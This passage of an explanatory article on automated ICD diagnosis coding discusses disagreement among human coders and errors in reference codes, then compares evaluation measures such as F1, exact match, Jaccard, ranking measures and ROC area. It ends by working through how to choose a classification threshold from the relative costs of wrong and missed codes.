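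Sammani's team found much better agreement in cardiology. A second coder recoded 100 letters without seeing the original codes, and kappa was 0.78 for four-character codes and 0.85 for three-character codes. The original coder worked only in cardiology, and the team had removed codes with fewer than 50 examples.

Experts coding Russian diagnosis texts also agreed more on shorter codes. In *RuCCoD*, Nesterov, Sakhovskiy and colleagues (2025) had three medical experts code the same entries and accepted a code if at least two of them chose it. Accepted codes made up 50% of all the different codes the experts proposed, or 74% when the researchers compared only the broader code groups. The experts' exact codes are therefore a less reliable reference for scoring a system than their code groups.

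### How often coders are right

Measuring the accuracy of codes requires a better reference, usually from an expert who reviews the record again. *Systematic Review of Discharge Coding Accuracy* (Burns, Rigby and colleagues, 2012) covered 32 such studies and found a median accuracy of 80.3% for the primary diagnosis, so in a typical study about one primary diagnosis in five was coded incorrectly. An earlier review, cited by Nesterov and colleagues, reported accuracy ranging from 53% to 98%.

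Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, compared how people and software coded the same lines from the diagnosis lists of 100 rheumatology outpatient letters in Salford, England. Two rheumatologists coded the lines with SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with far more diagnosis concepts than ICD-10, so the figures do not apply directly to ICD. A panel of clinicians then agreed on reference codes for 102 lines.

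| Exact matches | All lines | One finding | Several findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two rheumatologists with each other | 73% | 82% | 8% |
| Rheumatologists with the panel (average) | 78% | 88% | 21% |
| Software with the panel | 62% | 77% | 0% |

The comparison somewhat favours the rheumatologists, because they sat on the panel and it could see their codes while deciding. Few lines had several findings, so the figures in the last column are rough, but both people and software clearly did much worse on these lines.

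Exact matching also makes the software look worse than it was. The panel judged 88% of its answers good or acceptable, so most of the answers that differed from the reference still captured what the doctor meant. The remaining errors could be serious. For example, the software coded "RAD" as reactive airway disease in a line about coronary arteries. But it correctly coded "mild colitis" as colitis, where one rheumatologist had chosen only disorder of the colon, a code the panel rejected.

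Even codes settled by an expert can be doubtful. In the humanitarian study, a more experienced coder resolved disagreements after seeing both sets of codes. Where each coder had assigned a single code, this arbitrator sided with one of them in 69% of disputes and chose a different code in the rest. In one published example, a woman returned about foot pain. Both coders assigned R53.1 (weakness), which the note does not mention. The arbitrator replaced all their codes with R26.89 (an abnormality of gait), which the note does not mention either.

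### Differences in coding style

Coders can also disagree without either being wrong. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, compared two teams' codes for the same 110 outpatient notes. On average, both teams used 73% of the codes that either used for a note. Two clinical coders then checked every code and removed those the note did not support (10% of one team's codes and 14% of the other's), but agreement rose only to 77%.

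In one case, the first team coded a patient's constipation as K59.09 (other constipation) and added Z28.310 (not vaccinated against COVID-19). The second team chose K59.00 (constipation, unspecified) and added G82.50 (quadriplegia). The two sets have no code in common, but a professional auditor accepted all four codes. A system that returned one set would have an F1 of 0 if the other were used as the correct answer.

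Shing and colleagues call such habits "coding style". They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, code notes from five datasets, with and without a description of each dataset's style. The description covered points such as whether to code every documented problem and whether to infer conditions from medication. Adding it raised F1 from 0.29 to 0.55 on one set of outpatient notes. On the 110 shared notes, F1 against the first team's codes rose from 0.48 to 0.70. On the inpatient summaries in MIMIC-IV, F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.46, perhaps because the researchers had designed their list of habits around outpatient visits.

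These gains show how much a mismatch in conventions can lower a score. They do not mean that the model's coding became more correct, because it was imitating habits that the researchers had inferred from earlier reference codes. Some of those habits, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor recorded only as probable, may come close to breaking the rules.

In an example from *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), an AI agent that looks up codes with software tools found both reference codes for a patient and added G47.33, obstructive sleep apnoea. The extra code counted as a false positive because the annotators left out past conditions not treated during the visit. It would have been defensible under inpatient conventions.

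### Random and systematic errors

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a human label as the true value plus an error. This error often has a pattern, because some items are harder than others and some annotators are less careful. Many methods for training on faulty labels nevertheless assume that it is random.

Random mistakes do limited damage if there are enough examples. Suppose 10% of entries for plain hypertension have a wrong code, and the wrong codes are scattered over the whole list. A model trained on them learns a score of about 0.9 for I10 and close to 0 for everything else, so it still suggests the right code. Random omissions can do more harm. If coders record a condition only 40% of the time, the model learns a score of about 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 always hides the code. Under-coding also affects the Danish hospital records discussed in the section on whether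 a score can be read as a probability.

A model trained on systematic coding errors learns to repeat them. If coders give most patients with a narrowed spinal canal the code for low back pain, the model learns to do the same. More data with the same error only makes the model more confident in the wrong code. The test set usually comes from the same coders, so the evaluation also counts the mistake as correct.

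Kim, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Noise*, found this pattern in radiology. Several of them worked at CodaMetrix, a coding company. At least two expert coders reviewed the original ICD-10 codes of each of 29,826 radiology notes, and a third settled disagreements. The original and reviewed code sets were identical for 65% of notes. The reviewers matched each other 72% of the time. Seeing the original codes may have made them agree more often.

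The most common difference was that one code replaced another. In two fifths of these cases, the new code was in a different chapter of the classification. The original coders often recorded a symptom where the note supported a diagnosis. For example, they coded low back pain (M54.5) for patients whose scans showed spinal stenosis (M48.061). The official rules allow symptom codes when no related diagnosis has been confirmed.

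Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the original codes and tested them against both the original and the reviewed codes. They measured mean average precision, which is high when the notes that should have a code rank above those that should not. For 16 codes with systematic errors, it was 88.5% against the original codes and 48.1% against the reviewed ones. They give the same two figures for all 100 codes in the study, but their count of how much each code changed rules out an average drop that large. Of the ten notes that the classifier ranked highest for low back pain, only three had that code after review.

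They then trained the classifiers to treat notes with a related diagnosis code as a separate class from notes with only the symptom code. Performance rose to 63.3% against the reviewed codes but fell to 73.5% against the original codes. A hospital that had only the original codes would have wrongly concluded that the change made the classifiers worse.

### Apparent errors that were correct

Sammani's team tested their network on 5,089 later cardiology letters. The network suggested many codes that the coder had not assigned, and these counted as false positives. A doctor reviewed up to 100 of these letters for each three-character code and found that, on average, 83% of the suggestions were correct.

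The share was 97% for acute myocardial infarction (I21), 93% for type 2 diabetes (E11), 87% for lipid disorders (E78) and 60% for hypertension (I10). The network often detected diabetes from a prescription for metformin or gliclazide when the coder had missed it. Prescriptions were less reliable evidence of hypertension because doctors also prescribe drugs such as amlodipine and perindopril for other heart conditions. The network also sometimes incorrectly treated "type II" in the name of a heart defect as a sign of diabetes.

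A correction of this size can change how a system is judged. Suppose a model suggests a code for 100 patients and the human coder had assigned it to 70 of them, so that precision measured against the coder is 0.70. If 83% of the other 30 suggestions (about 25) are also correct, the true precision is about 0.95.

The result is strong evidence that coders had missed diagnoses, but the exact percentage is less certain. One doctor, apparently Sammani, did the review and knew that the network had suggested every code under examination. The review did not cover letters where both the coder and the network had omitted a code, so it cannot give a corrected figure for recall. A suggestion can also be medically correct but break the coding rules. Del-Pinto's team told their coders not to infer diagnoses that the text did not state, so a prescription for metformin would not justify a diabetes code.

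Reference codes can also contain extra diagnoses. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) studies the related task of deciding whether a pathology report has a finding that must be reported. The researchers reviewed 30 reports that their model had apparently missed and found nothing reportable in 26 of them, some of which explicitly stated that there were no malignant cells. Nine of 30 apparent false positives had clearly reportable findings.

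Faulty human codes can be worse training data than a model's codes. Nesterov's team copied 865,539 Russian outpatient records and had a model replace the doctors' codes in the copy with codes based on the doctors' written conclusions. They trained one network on each version to predict diagnoses from a patient's earlier records, and tested both on 494 records that experts had coded by hand. The network trained on the model's codes had a weighted F1 (an average in which common codes count more) of 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the one trained on the doctors' codes.

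Part of this advantage may come from shared conventions, because the relabelling model learned from experts who followed the same guidelines as those who coded the test set. The model also made systematic errors of its own. It replaced the code for an old heart attack (I25.2) with other codes in tens of thousands of records, and the second network became much worse at predicting I25.2.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

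A model can be more accurate than the rate at which human coders agree with each other, although researchers often assume it can't. Suppose a kind of entry has two plausible codes, and each coder independently picks the right one 80% of the time. Two coders will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. A model trained on many such entries learns to always assign the more common code, so it is right every time and matches each coder 80% of the time.

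The coders' mistakes limit the score this model can get. A perfect model would appear only 80% accurate when tested against one coder's codes, and a model that scored 90% on the same test would have to reproduce some of that coder's mistakes.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea with simulated annotators. Two annotators labelled items with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58, while the model's average F1 against them was 0.67. The model also scored higher under many other conditions, including some in which one annotator was more likely than the other to say yes.

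The model could perform worse than the annotators when they used information that it did not have, as clinical coders with the whole record often do. The missing information then limits the model's performance, and the rate of agreement between coders does not measure that limit.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to use agreement between coders to set an upper limit on their accuracy when nobody knows the true answers. The theory applies to tasks with one correct label, such as choosing the main diagnosis. Two coders agree whenever both are right. If both have accuracy a, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, they agree in at least a² of cases. Their accuracy is therefore at most the square root of their agreement rate. On the humanitarian notes with one code from each coder, agreement was 62%, so a typical coder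 was right at most 79% of the time.

Xu and colleagues also found that the model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the coders' majority vote, provided that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. If coders agree with each other 64% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about 80%. A model that matches their majority vote 85% of the time must then be more accurate than the average coder. The test set has to be large enough that this result is unlikely to be due to luck. By Xu and colleagues' formula, these figures would give about 70% confidence with 1,000 cases and more than 99% with 3,000.

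The condition for this minimum fails when the errors are systematic. Kim's classifiers had learned the original coders' preference for symptom codes, so they tended to repeat the coders' mistakes. Their close match with the original codes was therefore weak evidence of their accuracy, and only a new review by expert coders revealed the problem.

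## Measures of accuracy and what each one hides

Even with flawless reference codes, the same system can look excellent or poor depending on the measure. Schlegel and colleagues tested one of their networks on 4,378 outpatient notes from Taipei, with these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve (micro) | 98.8% |
| Recall at 5 | 79.6% |
| Micro-F1 | 62.5% |
| Exact match | 33.6% |
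| Macro-F1 | 21.2% |

All these figures come from the same model and notes. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows why they differ so much.

Suppose a classifier scores four diagnosis texts for four codes: I10 (hypertension), E11.9 (type 2 diabetes without complications), J18.9 (pneumonia) and D86.9 (sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease). The reference codes are in bold.

| Text | I10 | E11.9 | J18.9 | D86.9 |
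|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.95** | **0.80** | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 3 | **0.55** | 0.15 | **0.85** | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.70 | **0.65** | 0.08 | **0.30** |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier suggests eight codes, of which six are correct. It wrongly suggests diabetes for text 2 and hypertension for text 4, and it misses the sarcoidosis in text 4.

### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

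Micro-F1 pools all 16 decisions. With 6 true positives (TP), 2 false positives (FP) and 1 false negative (FN), it is:

micro-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 12 / (12 + 2 + 1) = 0.80

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each code. These are 0.86 for I10, 0.80 for E11.9, 1 for J18.9 and 0 for D86.9, so macro-F1 is 0.66.

Common codes dominate micro-F1. If the test set had another 1,000 texts that needed only I10 and the classifier coded them all correctly, micro-F1 would rise to almost 1. Macro-F1 would rise only to 0.70, because the classifier would still miss sarcoidosis.

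Macro-F1 has the opposite weakness because it gives a code with one test example as much weight as a code with thousands. If D86.9 had scored 0.51 instead of 0.30, that one decision would have raised macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.91.

In practice, macro-F1 mostly reflects performance on rare codes. *Code Like Humans* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a code's F1 rises with its number of training examples up to about 100, then levels off. In *Bridging the Version Gap*, Liu and Nguyen (2026) trained a model on records coded in both ICD-9 and ICD-10, which gave it more examples of rare diseases. With about 26,000 ICD-10 codes, its micro-F1 was 0.571, compared with a published 0.570 for the classifier PLM-ICD, while its macro-F1 was 0.112, compared with 0.049. Micro-F1 alone would have shown little difference between the models, though the comparison is approximate because the two tests used differently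 prepared data.

Separate figures for rare and common codes are easier to interpret than a macro average. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* reports such figures for 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. PLM-ICD scored a micro-F1 of 0.656 for codes with more than 1,000 training examples and 0.227 for codes with 100 or fewer. CodeSeeker, a system in which a language model works through a fixed series of steps, scored 0.607 for the common codes and 0.560 for the rare ones.

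CodeSeeker failed almost completely on injuries and their external causes, which need several matching codes, although it looks like the safer choice on the figures above. Its F1 on these codes was below 0.03 at every level of rarity, while PLM-ICD's ranged from 0.26 to 0.44.

### Exact match and overlap

The exact match rate is the share of records for which the suggested codes are identical to the reference codes. In the example, only texts 1 and 3 qualify, so the rate is 0.50. The Jaccard score gives credit for partial overlap by dividing the number of codes that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. The four texts score 1, 1/2, 1 and 1/3, for an average of 0.71.

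Gan and colleagues criticise coding research for leaving out these two measures, because studies of human coders often use them. They also point out that a single error in a record may force a coder to review the whole note, so a nearly correct set of codes may save little work.

Exact match counts a record as correct only if every code is right. None of six published models achieved this on more than 1.1% of MIMIC records, whereas human coders achieved it on 54% in one British study of 50 cases and 67.5% at a British hospital. These were different patients, however, and exact match becomes much harder as the number of codes per record grows. If each of 16 codes is right 75% of the time, independently of the others, all 16 are right in only 1% of records.

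Gan and colleagues also calculated a Jaccard score of 42% for PLM-ICD on the ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV. They compare this with a median accuracy of 83% in studies of British coders and conclude that the model is at best half as good as an average person. That comparison is rough, since the British studies defined accuracy in various ways. Jaccard is also a harsher measure than F1. For a single record, the two are related by:

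Jaccard = F1 / (2 − F1)

An F1 of 0.59 corresponds to a Jaccard score of 0.42. The 73% overlap between the two coding teams of Shing and colleagues is also a Jaccard score, but it comes from outpatient notes, which need fewer codes. A fairer human benchmark would use the same measure on the same records.

Neither exact match nor Jaccard measures the order of the codes. US rules require an underlying disease to be coded before its manifestation, and the main diagnosis usually has the most influence on the payment group. A system that returned the right codes in the wrong order would get a perfect score on every measure described so far. Gan and colleagues recommend that researchers score the order too, since the MIMIC data include it.

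### Precision and recall at k

Hospitals that show coders a ranked list need to know what is in its first few places. Precision at k is the share of the top k codes that are correct, and recall at k is the share of correct codes that are among the top k. Averaged over the four texts, they are:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Recall at k | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

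A list of three codes includes the sarcoidosis code that the 0.5 threshold excluded. Precision at 3 looks poor only because no text has three correct codes, so even a perfect list would score 0.58.

Researchers disagree about whether precision or recall matters more. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), Mullenbach and colleagues prefer precision for a list that a user reviews. Nuzumlalı and colleagues prefer recall, because searching a record for a missing code takes longer than rejecting a wrong suggestion.

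Their argument about the work involved is persuasive, but the choice between precision and recall matters less when the list has a fixed length. Both measures count the correct codes in the top k. Precision divides that count by k and recall divides it by the number of reference codes, so for any one record, improving one also improves the other. Nuzumlalı's model had higher precision and recall at 5 than the best earlier model. With a threshold instead of a fixed list, its micro-recall was higher (0.71 against 0.58) but its micro-precision was lower (0.66 against 0.69).

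When each short text has one reference code and gets one suggestion, precision, recall and accuracy are equal. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026) tests 3,664 short queries this way. The figures differ only for a keyword search that found nothing for 393 queries, because a missing suggestion lowers recall but not precision.

Gan and colleagues suggest that a model with high precision at 1 could also check finished records for missing codes. If its top code is right 95% of the time, they argue, the hospital could ask a coder to look again whenever that code is absent. But fewer than 95% of these warnings would be justified. Suppose that in 100 records the model's top code is right 95 times, and the coder has already recorded 93 of those correct codes and none of the five wrong ones. The system would raise seven warnings, and only two would be justified.

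### Mean average precision and wasted reading

Mean average precision summarises the whole ranking without a fixed k. A text's average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated from the top of its list down to each correct code. For text 4, the correct codes are in second and third place, so its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. The other texts each have 1, so the mean across texts is 0.90. Some researchers instead rank the texts for each code and average over the codes, so two figures with this name may not be comparable.

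A clinical coder would have trouble relating the 0.90 to a day's work. *Creating a computer assisted ICD coding system* (Marcou, Berti-Equille and Novelli, 2024) proposes RankErrors@Recall, or RE@R, which is the number of wrong codes a coder reads, going down the list, before finding a given percentage of the correct ones. In the example, RE@100 is 1 for text 4, where hypertension is wrongly listed above both correct codes, and 0 for the other texts. The average is 0.25 wrong codes per text.

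Marcou and colleagues find recall at k easier to understand than most ranking measures, but the right k depends on the patient. A list of five codes may be enough for a day visit for chemotherapy, but for a hospital stay with 16 codes, even five correct suggestions give a recall of only 31%. RE@R avoids this problem because it never counts correct codes as wasted reading, however many there are.

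They also found that tuning networks for F1 does not give the best list. They trained networks to predict intensive-care patients' codes from age, sex and prescribed drugs, and chose the settings that did best on various measures. Networks chosen for ranking quality had an RE@R about 5% better than those chosen for micro-F1. The gain is small, and the researchers have not yet tested whether a lower RE@R saves coders time, but RE@R still estimates a coder's effort more directly than F1 does.

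### Why the ROC area looks excellent

For each threshold, the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of absent codes that the system wrongly suggests. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct code has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

The example has 7 correct and 9 wrong combinations of text and code, which makes 63 pairs of one correct and one wrong combination. The wrong one scores higher in five of these pairs, so the area under the ROC curve is 58/63, or 0.92. The area under the precision-recall curve, calculated as average precision over all 16 scores together, is 0.91.

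Suppose the list grows to 1,000 codes. None of the 996 new codes applies to any of the texts, and the classifier gives them all scores near zero. There are now 3,993 wrong combinations and 27,951 pairs, but only five pairs are still in the wrong order. The ROC area rises to 0.9998 even though the classifier's suggestions have not changed, while the precision-recall area stays at 0.91.

When a code is rare, the area under the ROC curve can be high even if most of the classifier's suggestions of that code are wrong. Suppose 10 of 10,000 texts need the code, and the classifier scores 100 of the other texts above all 10 and the rest below them. The ROC area is 0.99, because each of the 10 outranks 99% of the texts that don't need the code. But a threshold low enough to find all 10 also lets through the 100 that don't need it, so precision is 9%. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.05.

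Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead when positive cases are rare because of an intuitive but wrong reading of specificity, the share of absent codes that a system correctly leaves out. Even at 99% specificity, a system would wrongly assign a code to about 100 of 9,990 texts where it doesn't apply.

Published results show the same gap between ROC area and other measures. Liu and Nguyen's model had a micro-averaged ROC area of 99.7% on the full code list but a macro-F1 of 11.2%. Gan and colleagues note that PLM-ICD had ROC areas above 95% on three MIMIC datasets but a mean average precision below 70% on each. They recommend reporting both measures.

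The precision-recall area has its own problem, because it depends on how common a code is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 texts needed the code and 1% of the others still outranked them all, the ROC area would again be 0.99, but the precision-recall area would be 0.78 instead of 0.05. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore rejects the common claim that the precision-recall area is always better for rare outcomes. It shows that this measure can favour improvements for patient groups in which the condition is more common.

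This objection matters most when researchers use the ROC area to choose between models. To estimate how many false suggestions to expect, a hospital still needs to know the precision as well as the ROC area.

### How the choice of codes changes the result

The list of permitted codes can affect a result as much as the model does. In the July 2026 preprint by Singh and colleagues, micro-F1 fell from 0.709 with 50 codes to 0.527 with 15,761, while macro-F1 fell much further, from 0.651 to 0.256. Most of the added difficulty was therefore in the rare codes.

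The 50-code system has the higher F1 but is less useful than the full system. Summaries had an average of 13.2 reference codes with the full list but only 5.3 with the short one, because the researchers had dropped every code outside the 50. If the 50-code system were scored against all 13.2 codes, its recall would be about 28% and its F1 about 0.40, well below the full system's 0.527.

Small code sets are common in this research. Of 25 studies Gan and colleagues examined, eight reported results only for the top 50 codes. In MIMIC-III, those codes make up 34% of all codes assigned. Even with the top 800 codes, only 20% of hospital stays could be coded completely.

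Testing on a short list of codes can also change which model appears best. In a replication study that Gan and colleagues cite, a simple convolutional network ranked fourth of six models by ROC area on 50 codes and last on the full list. A hospital that relied on the 50-code results could therefore buy the wrong system.

Some researchers remove rare codes because they expect the model to learn nothing about them, or to do worse on the other codes if they are kept. Marcou and colleagues tested both assumptions by training one network on all 5,871 billing codes in their data and another on a selection of 613. The selection left out codes with fewer than 100 occurrences and whole chapters that earlier researchers had considered hard to predict from drugs.

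The full network did just as well on the selected codes, so leaving out the rare ones did not improve accuracy. On the complete list, the full network found about 4 percentage points more of the correct codes in its top 30, and it had learned something about more than three quarters of the rare codes. These results come from small networks that used prescriptions rather than text, so they may not hold for every design.

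Schlegel's team seems to have found the opposite when they removed every code with fewer than 100 training examples. Recall at 5 fell only from 69.1% to 68.4%, and training time halved. But the model could then never suggest about 16% of the different codes in their validation notes. This barely lowered recall at 5, which is averaged over notes, because few notes have a rare code. The shorter list may be good enough for a hospital that wants to save doctors time on routine visits, but it would be useless for a registry of rare diseases.

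### Partial credit for near misses

Most studies count a code as correct only if every character matches. Several researchers also give partial credit for a code in the right part of the classification. The simplest way to do this is to shorten the codes before comparing them. *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (2025) calculates F1 at three levels of detail, for example I25.42, I25.4 and I25.

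Singh and colleagues use path-F1, which adds all the higher levels of each code to both sets before calculating F1. Take a patient whose reference code is I12.9, hypertensive chronic kidney disease, and a system that suggests I10, plain hypertension:

- The reference path is the circulatory chapter, hypertensive diseases, I12 and I12.9.
- The suggested path is the circulatory chapter, hypertensive diseases and I10.

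The paths share two steps. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and path-F1 is 0.57, whereas exact matching gives 0.

With the full code list, partial credit raised the F1 of Singh's system from 0.527 to 0.623. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, the best general-purpose model had an F1 of 0.430 on exact codes and 0.538 when a match two levels higher in the code hierarchy counted as correct. Near misses therefore account for a real share of the errors, but most of the shortfall from a perfect score remains even with lenient scoring.

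The distance between two codes in the classification is a poor guide to the consequences of confusing them. E78.2 is mixed hyperlipidaemia, and E78.5 is unspecified hyperlipidaemia. Schlegel and colleagues found patients who had one of these codes from a hospital stay and the other from an outpatient visit within the following week. The mix-up is harmless in a count of people with lipid disorders, which uses only the category E78.

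I11.0 and I11.9 are just as close to each other, and confusing them gives the same path-F1 of 0.75. But I11.0 is hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, and I11.9 is the same disease without it. If the two were confused, a researcher using these codes to find patients with heart failure would miss some or include the wrong ones.

A hospital can avoid this problem by grouping codes according to their use, so that an error matters only if it changes the result someone needs. For billing, it can check whether the suggested codes lead to the same payment group as the reference codes. For a disease count, it can check whether both sets of codes fall in the same category.

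### Measures for a candidate list and for unattended assignment

Micro-F1 with exact matching is still the usual headline figure, and Cheng and colleagues used it as their main measure in October 2026. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* defends F1 as the most useful single summary because wrong codes and missing codes both do harm. But an F1 of 0.80 can mean that every correct code is on the list and a third of the suggestions are wrong, or that every suggestion is right and a third of the correct codes are missing. A person choosing from candidates would much prefer the first list, but without a reviewer its wrong codes would go straight into the bill.

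Recall at k is the most useful figure for a candidate list, with k set to the number of codes the screen shows. If coders can scroll further, RE@R estimates how much they will have to read. Separate figures for rare codes show whether the list helps with the diagnoses coders are least likely to remember.

When the system assigns codes without human review, the exact match rate shows how many records need no correction. Precision and recall show whether the remaining errors are mostly false diagnoses or missed ones, but the main diagnosis and the order of the codes need a separate check. The hospital should measure all of these on the kind of records it plans to automate, because a good average over all patients can include a ward where the system fails.

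The same model can score very differently in the two uses. In the Taipei test, the top five suggestions included every reference code for 61.4% of notes, so a doctor could have coded those notes entirely from the list. The model's own selection was exactly right for only 33.6% of notes.

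## How a threshold trades recall against precision

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Whether the extra recall is worth having depends on how many wrong codes come with each correct one.

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 diagnosis entries that have 2,000 correct codes between them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) At a threshold of 0.5, the system suggests 1,500 codes, and 1,200 of them are correct. Precision is 1,200/1,500, or 0.80, recall is 1,200/2,000, or 0.60, and F1 is 0.69. The same calculation for two lower thresholds gives:

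| Threshold | Suggested | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Suggestions per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 6,000 | 1,840 | 4,160 | 160 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 6.0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 adds 900 suggestions, 400 correct and 500 wrong, or 1.25 wrong codes for each extra correct one. Lowering it further to 0.05 adds 3,600 suggestions, 240 correct and 3,360 wrong, or 14 wrong codes for each extra correct one.

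The overall precision at a threshold of 0.05 understates how many of the added codes are wrong. A precision of 0.31 means a little over two wrong codes for each correct one, but that average includes the easy codes that the system would have suggested at 0.5 anyway. To decide whether to lower a threshold, a hospital has to look only at the codes that the change would add.

Errors in the reference codes can make the loss of precision look larger than it is. If one in ten of the 3,360 codes counted as wrong was correct and the human coder had missed it, the last step would add 576 correct codes and 3,024 wrong ones, or about five wrong codes for each correct one. Such missed codes are common in Danish hospital records. In *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026) found many uncoded cases in these records by lowering the threshold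 to 0.05 or 0.1.

### What a wrong code and a missed code cost

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let p be the probability that a code is correct, c_FP the cost of suggesting a wrong code (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of missing a correct one (a false negative). If the system suggests the code, there is a probability of 1 − p that it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If the system leaves the code out, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Suggesting the code is cheaper when:

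(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Solving for p gives the rule:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed code is relative to a wrong one. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed code is nine times as bad as a wrong one, it is 0.1. Because p is a probability, a hospital can apply the rule to a classifier's scores only if they are calibrated. The scores in the example could be calibrated, since 44% of the codes with scores between 0.2 and 0.5 are correct, as are 7% of those between 0.05 and 0.2, and both percentages fall within their score ranges.

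**A candidate list.** When a person reviews the codes, both errors mainly cost time. Suppose a coder needs 2 seconds to reject a wrong suggestion and 38 seconds to notice and look up a missing code. The threshold should then be 2 / (2 + 38), or 0.05. If codes are slower to check and quicker to look up, at 5 and 20 seconds, it should be 5 / (5 + 20), or 0.2. The time that the errors in the example cost, in seconds per entry, is:

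| Threshold | 2 s to reject, 38 s to find | 5 s to reject, 20 s to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.0 | 17.5 |
| 0.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| 0.05 | 14.4 | 24.0 |

The long list is slightly faster than the medium one in the first case but takes twice as long in the second. A difference of a few seconds in how the screen works can therefore change which threshold is best. A hospital can measure those seconds with a stopwatch before choosing a threshold.

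If nobody checks the codes on a bill, a wrong code may lead the payer to refuse the claim or demand money back, while a missed code may only lower the payment. If a wrong code costs four times as much as a missed one, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8.

None of the three thresholds in the example is that high. At 0.5, the 300 wrong codes do as much harm as 1,200 missed codes, which cancels out the benefit of the 1,200 correct suggestions, so by this measure the system achieves nothing. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would remove the codes with scores between 0.5 and 0.8, which do more harm than good. The hospital would then need people to code whatever the system left out, so the threshold would also affect which records they review.

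The harm from an error also differs from code to code. A wrong code that leaves the payment group unchanged has little effect on the bill but may make a disease count inaccurate. Edin and colleagues note that Danish reimbursement calculations ignore the codes for external causes, which include suicide attempts. A hospital that considered only money would therefore never suggest these codes, although health authorities need them to monitor suicide.

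Weighting the training loss, as Ortega and colleagues did for rare codes, builds a cost ratio into a classifier's scores. With a weighting factor of 9, a threshold of 0.5 on the weighted scores gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.1 on ordinary scores. The cost rule also gives 0.1 when a missed code is counted as nine times as bad as a wrong one. A designer who then lowers the threshold to reflect the same ratio counts it twice.

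### The threshold with the best F1

Researchers usually have no figures for how bad a missed code is compared with a wrong one, so many choose the threshold that gives the best F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that this threshold is half the best F1 if the scores are calibrated.

A short calculation shows why. With TP correct suggestions, S suggestions in all and A reference codes:

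F1 = 2TP / (S + A)

Adding one more code with probability p of being correct raises the numerator of F1 by 2p on average and the denominator by 1, so it increases F1 only if p is larger than half the current F1. The system should therefore keep adding codes, from the highest score down, until the next code's probability falls below half the F1 reached so far. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

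In the example, F1 at a threshold of 0.2 is 0.727, and half of that is 0.364. Codes with scores between 0.2 and 0.364 must be lowering F1, so the best threshold is higher than 0.2. If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is about 0.37, based on the table, with an F1 of 0.73 or 0.74.

By the cost rule, a threshold of 0.37 is right when a missed code costs 0.63/0.37, or 1.7 times, as much as a wrong one. Nobody chose that ratio; it follows from the classifier's accuracy. It fits neither of the uses above, since a missed code cost 19 times as much as a wrong one for the candidate list with quick rejections and a quarter as much for the unattended bill. F1 cannot exceed 1, so with calibrated scores the F1-maximising threshold cannot exceed 0.5. Maximising F1 therefore cannot give a hospital the threshold of 0.8 it needs to bill only codes that are at least 80% certain.

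This result means that a worse classifier, which has a lower best F1, gets a lower threshold and so suggests codes on weaker evidence. It also means that whether the system suggests a code for one patient depends on the other patients in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, maximising F1 requires suggesting the item. If the rest of the batch instead consists of many items with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the system doesn't suggest the item.

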